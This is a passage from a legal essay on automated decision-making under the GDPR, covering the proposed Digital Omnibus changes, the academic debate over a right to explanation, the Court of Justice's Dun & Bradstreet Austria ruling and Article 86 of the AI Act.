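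The bank must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to reduce them. If the risk would be high without such measures, the bank must consult the data protection authority, which can prohibit the processing. Yeung and Bygrave saw a real danger that these assessments would turn into box-ticking. They compared the assessments with British financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, which relied on companies' own internal controls and assumed, too optimistically, that the companies' interests matched the regulator's goals.

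### The exceptions rewritten

The contract exception may soon become much wider. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would amend the GDPR and several other EU laws on data and technology. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, it would allow a solely automated decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank, for example, would no longer risk losing the exception because an employee could have made the decision.

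This change would keep the word "necessary" but remove most of its force. Every lender has to decide whether to lend before it enters into a loan contract, so that decision is always necessary in one sense. The stricter question is whether the lender needs to automate the decision, and under the proposal it would not matter that a human could make it instead. Bygrave remarked that the tightening of 2016 would depend on how strict the necessity test was, and the proposed test is lenient. Banks would also have little reason to rely on consent, with its awkward requirement that people give it freely.

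The campaign group EDRi (2026) criticised the new test for significantly expanding controllers' discretion. It also objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. This second change matters less than it might seem, because a bank that met none of the conditions would still be acting unlawfully. By 2022, Bygrave saw Article 22(1) as a right to object. A conditional permission would protect people better than such a right, since the conditions would apply whether or not anyone objected. It would add no protection to the law since the SCHUFA judgment, which treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

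The proposal had not become law by late October 2026. Member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). It still had none on 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

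White also reports that the governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, under which data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily count as personal. The definition affects automated decisions indirectly, because the GDPR's safeguards apply only to personal data.

The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further than the Commission proposes. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, but keeps stricter rules for sensitive data.

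A British bank that uses only ordinary financial data therefore no longer has to show that an automated refusal is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. These articles protect the applicant only through the safeguards, so Bygrave's worry about rights that people rarely use is more serious in Britain than it was under the old Article 22. If the bank adds health data to its model, the stricter rules apply.

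## Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

A woman whose online loan application is refused may want to know why. The bank could describe its program in general terms: the kinds of data it uses, how it scores applicants and what happens to those who score low. Or it could explain why it refused her, for example because two late payments last year pulled her score below the bank's limit. The dispute over a "right to explanation" is about whether the GDPR entitles her to the reasons for her particular decision after it is made.

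Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) share the wording of the access right in Article 15(1)(h). The first applies when a controller collects data from the person, and the second when it gets the data elsewhere. All three provisions require the controller to tell the person that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 describes, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for her. Only recital 71, which is not binding, goes further and refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

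### The case against a binding right

The debate grew after Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman asserted in a short 2016 workshop paper that the GDPR would create a right to explanation, though they did little to show where it came from. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, replied that people would get only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

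Their first argument is that recital 71 is not binding. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". A court can use a recital to resolve an ambiguity, but Wachter and colleagues found no ambiguity in Article 22(3), whose minimum safeguards do not include an explanation. They also thought it wrong to fine companies for breaching a duty that no binding provision clearly states.

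They considered the omission deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to human assessment and an explanation into the article itself. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested moving the explanation to a recital, and the final text does so.

Wachter and colleagues' other main argument is about timing. A controller that collects data from an applicant must inform her at that point, before there is any decision to explain. The access right has no such deadline, so she can use it after a refusal. They conceded that the wording alone does not settle what she can then demand. They pointed out that "envisaged" consequences lie in the future, and that national laws under the 1995 directive had mostly required only general information. In France and Britain, for example, controllers had to disclose the factors behind a decision but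 not the exact weight of each. Germany had enacted separate rights to the main reasons for an unfavourable decision and to the "logical structure" of the processing. The first right would have been unnecessary if the logic already included the reasons.

In their 2017 chapter, Mendoza and Bygrave drew a different conclusion from the timing. They argued that Article 13 covers information about future decisions, but that Articles 14 and 15 may also cover decisions already made. Under Article 14, a controller that obtains data from a third party may have up to a month to inform the person, and may have made its decision by then.

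The drafting history is strong evidence that lawmakers chose not to include a right to an explanation in Article 22. It is weaker evidence about the access right, because Parliament's amendment concerned a different article. Wachter and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a court might read a right to an explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires.

### What makes information meaningful

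Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, called this reply an overreaction to Goodman and Flaxman. They argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed a functional test under which the information must at least enable her to exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. For example, she has to understand a refusal well enough to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

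On this test, the line between describing a system and explaining a decision matters less. A general description may be enough if the bank applies three simple rules, because the applicant can work out which one she failed, but not if the program combines hundreds of variables. Selbst and Powles therefore opposed a fixed formula, such as always requiring a list of the principal factors, since there might be other useful ways to explain a neural network. But they accepted that a controller cannot lawfully use a technology that cannot meet the legal requirement.

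How much information this test requires depends on what contesting a decision involves, which is where Bygrave's argument starts. If contesting only means asking for a second look, an applicant needs to know almost nothing.

### Bygrave's argument from the right to contest

In his 2022 text, Bygrave calls it "the better view" that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation after the decision, and he thinks the law should contain one. He cites "Minding the Machine v2.0" for the core of the argument, which runs as follows:

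1. Article 22(3) gives people a right to contest an automated decision.
2. A right to contest is really a right of review.
3. A review must involve giving reasons, at least if it is to be fair.
4. The three information provisions support the same conclusion, as does the duty in Article 5(1)(a) to process data fairly and transparently.

He adds that the right "arguably" also follows from the controller's general accountability under Articles 5(2) and 24. He finds no such right in the 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, also relied on the right to contest.

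The third step is the weakest. A bank employee could review the applicant's file, listen to her and make a new decision without anyone explaining why the program refused her application. Recital 71 lists the explanation and the right to challenge the decision separately, which suggests that its drafters did not think one included the other. The link between review and reasons is also most familiar from public law. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on automation in EU public bodies, describes the duty to give reasons as a pillar of administrative law that enables individuals to challenge decisions and courts to review them. It isn't obvious that a bank, which is not a public authority, owes its customers the same duty.

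However, a fresh look only helps if the reviewer notices what went wrong. Suppose the program has confused the applicant with a neighbour who defaulted on a loan. She could spot the mistake at once if she knew a default had counted against her, but the employee may see nothing odd in the file. Without reasons, she can do little more than repeat her request. Bygrave's third step is therefore convincing as a claim about what makes review effective, but less convincing as a claim about what "contest" means.

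This makes the fourth step more important than it looks. If the access right already entitles the applicant to reasons, there is no need to infer that entitlement from the word "contest". The access right also covers more decisions, because the safeguards in Article 22(3) do not apply to decisions that a statute authorises.

### Cognitive sovereignty and trade secrets

Bygrave also thinks people have an interest in understanding for its own sake. He calls this interest "cognitive sovereignty" and defines it as a person's ability and entitlement to understand, with reasonable accuracy, their surroundings and their place in them, particularly what these mean for the choices they can make.

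He takes the term from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in 1986 that people in modern societies were losing the ability to judge for themselves what endangers them and depended increasingly on experts. Beck seemed to think that people had this sovereignty only if they could rely mainly on their own knowledge and experience, which Bygrave considers impossible. In Bygrave's view, it depends on whether a person can obtain and use reliable knowledge from others, and social connections partly determine that. He bases the entitlement on human dignity, since people learn who they are partly by understanding the world and their position in it. He adds the practical reason that nobody would survive long without such understanding.

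Groups can have this interest too. The residents of a neighbourhood, for example, may need to know how a system works when it affects all of them. The GDPR does less for groups, because it covers only data about identifiable individuals.

Bygrave asks whether the term is just a "cumbersome, pretentious expression" for a simple interest. He answers that the usual words, such as autonomy, dignity and privacy, mean something else, and that a weighty name may help the interest compete with strong opposing ones, such as a company's wish to keep its algorithms secret. Selbst and Powles had acknowledged that explanations have intrinsic value, but warned that a vague appeal to autonomy would fare badly against a concrete interest such as trade secrecy, and that it gives little guidance on how much explanation is enough.

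This is a fair objection to cognitive sovereignty as a legal test, since a bank cannot work out from "reasonable accuracy" what to write to an applicant. But as a justification, the concept covers a case that the functional test handles badly. Someone who has already found a loan elsewhere and does not intend to contest the refusal may still feel that she is owed an answer.

The GDPR gives mixed guidance on trade secrets. Under Recital 63, access should not adversely affect trade secrets or software copyright, but this should not lead a controller to refuse all information. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued in 2017 that EU law in effect gives priority to the individual's interest in understanding. Bygrave thinks it "perhaps more accurate" that neither this interest nor the interest in secrecy cancels out the other. He favours compromises that promote understanding as far as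 possible without unduly weakening trade secret protection. Several methods can convey some of a program's logic without revealing its source code, but he cites research by Maja Brkan and Grégory Bonnet which found that these methods tend not to give non-experts the right level of detail.

### Whether an explanation is what people need

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, doubted that lawyers should put so much effort into a right to an explanation. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people get information that does not help them. They noted that credit and finance companies had been subject to transparency rules for years, and that this had not necessarily brought customers justice. The harm also often arises from how a system classifies whole groups, while data protection law mainly gives rights to individuals. A woman who learns that her postcode lowered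 her score still cannot tell whether the program treats everyone in her district unfairly.

They still thought explanations could help individuals, especially "subject-centric" ones, which cover only the part of a model around one person's case instead of the whole model. But they expected more from other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to erasure, impact assessments and certification. They also wanted regulators and campaign groups to be able to examine entire systems for accuracy and bias.

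Bygrave agrees with much of this, as his praise for the right to human review suggests. He adds that explanations do not by themselves prevent unfairness, particularly where one side has far more power. This is compatible with his view that a right to explanation exists. By his own argument, however, explanation and review are hard to separate, because the applicant needs reasons to get a fair review.

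### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

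The agency lost in 2019. It had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found this insufficient. She then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had already told her enough. When she challenged this, a Vienna court found signs that the information she had received was false. The information showed very good credit standing, but the operator had used an unfavourable assessment.

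An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended that the agency list the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court of Justice held that the access right gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced in their case.

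The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The bank in the loan example might tell the applicant that it would have approved the same loan if she had earned €300 more a month.

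This suggestion resembles a method that Wachter and Mittelstadt developed with Chris Russell after their article against the right to explanation. Such "counterfactual" explanations describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without revealing how the model works. Many different changes may have led to approval, and a company can choose to mention the least embarrassing one. The applicant who hears about the €300 does not learn that her postcode also counted against her. The Court did not say that such an explanation is always sufficient, and its requirement that people can understand which data the controller used should rule out the least detailed explanations.

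The Court also held that complexity does not excuse a controller from its duty to explain. This is a problem for opaque models, because the usual techniques for explaining them afterwards produce approximations. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* argues that these approximations become less reliable as models become more complex, and may lead people to trust a wrong account. It concludes that the right is feasible only for models that humans can interpret. The word "actually" in the judgment supports this, because a plausible approximation may not describe what the program did. A bank with a model it cannot explain may therefore have to replace it, as Selbst and Powles accepted.

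The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information when this would compromise a trade secret. A controller that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. This is close to the compromise Bygrave described, and doesn't go as far as Malgieri and Comandé, who give the individual priority. The company no longer decides alone what is secret, but the applicant may have to wait for a ruling before she gets an answer.

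The Court's reasoning is closest to that of Selbst and Powles. It derived the right from the words "meaningful information", which it interpreted as requiring what a person needs to express a view and contest the decision. The judgment confirms Bygrave's conclusion and uses a version of his third step. The Court held that if people could not understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it, their rights would not "satisfy in full" their protective purpose. This claim is more modest than Bygrave's, because it leaves open that review without reasons may have some value. The Court also used the point only to interpret the right of access, so it did not have to find a duty to give reasons in the word "contest".

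On the Court's reading, Wachter and colleagues were wrong about the access right. But the Court used recital 71 as a guide to a binding provision, which is the role they said recitals have. It did not discuss the drafting history that they considered so important. As they argued, a person can still demand this explanation only for a solely automated decision with serious enough effects. The phone customer could demand one because, since the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision.

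### A second right under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. Article 86 lets a person ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

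Unlike the GDPR's access right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a bank clerk really weighs the score before refusing a loan, the applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), but she may have one under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the 2025 judgment it matters most for decisions that humans really influence. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year's amendments to the act postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027, and the right will have little practical effect before then.

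Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, regard Article 86 as a "full-fledged" right to explanation. They contrast it with Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, which in their view mainly entitle people to information and do not establish a substantive right to a detailed explanation. That contrast is hard to maintain after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, although the Court asked for a concise explanation rather than a detailed one. Dirutigliano and Baldini also point to the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who work through apps such as ride-hailing services. Its right to human review expressly includes an explanation, a link that Bygrave had to infer from the word "contest" in the GDPR.
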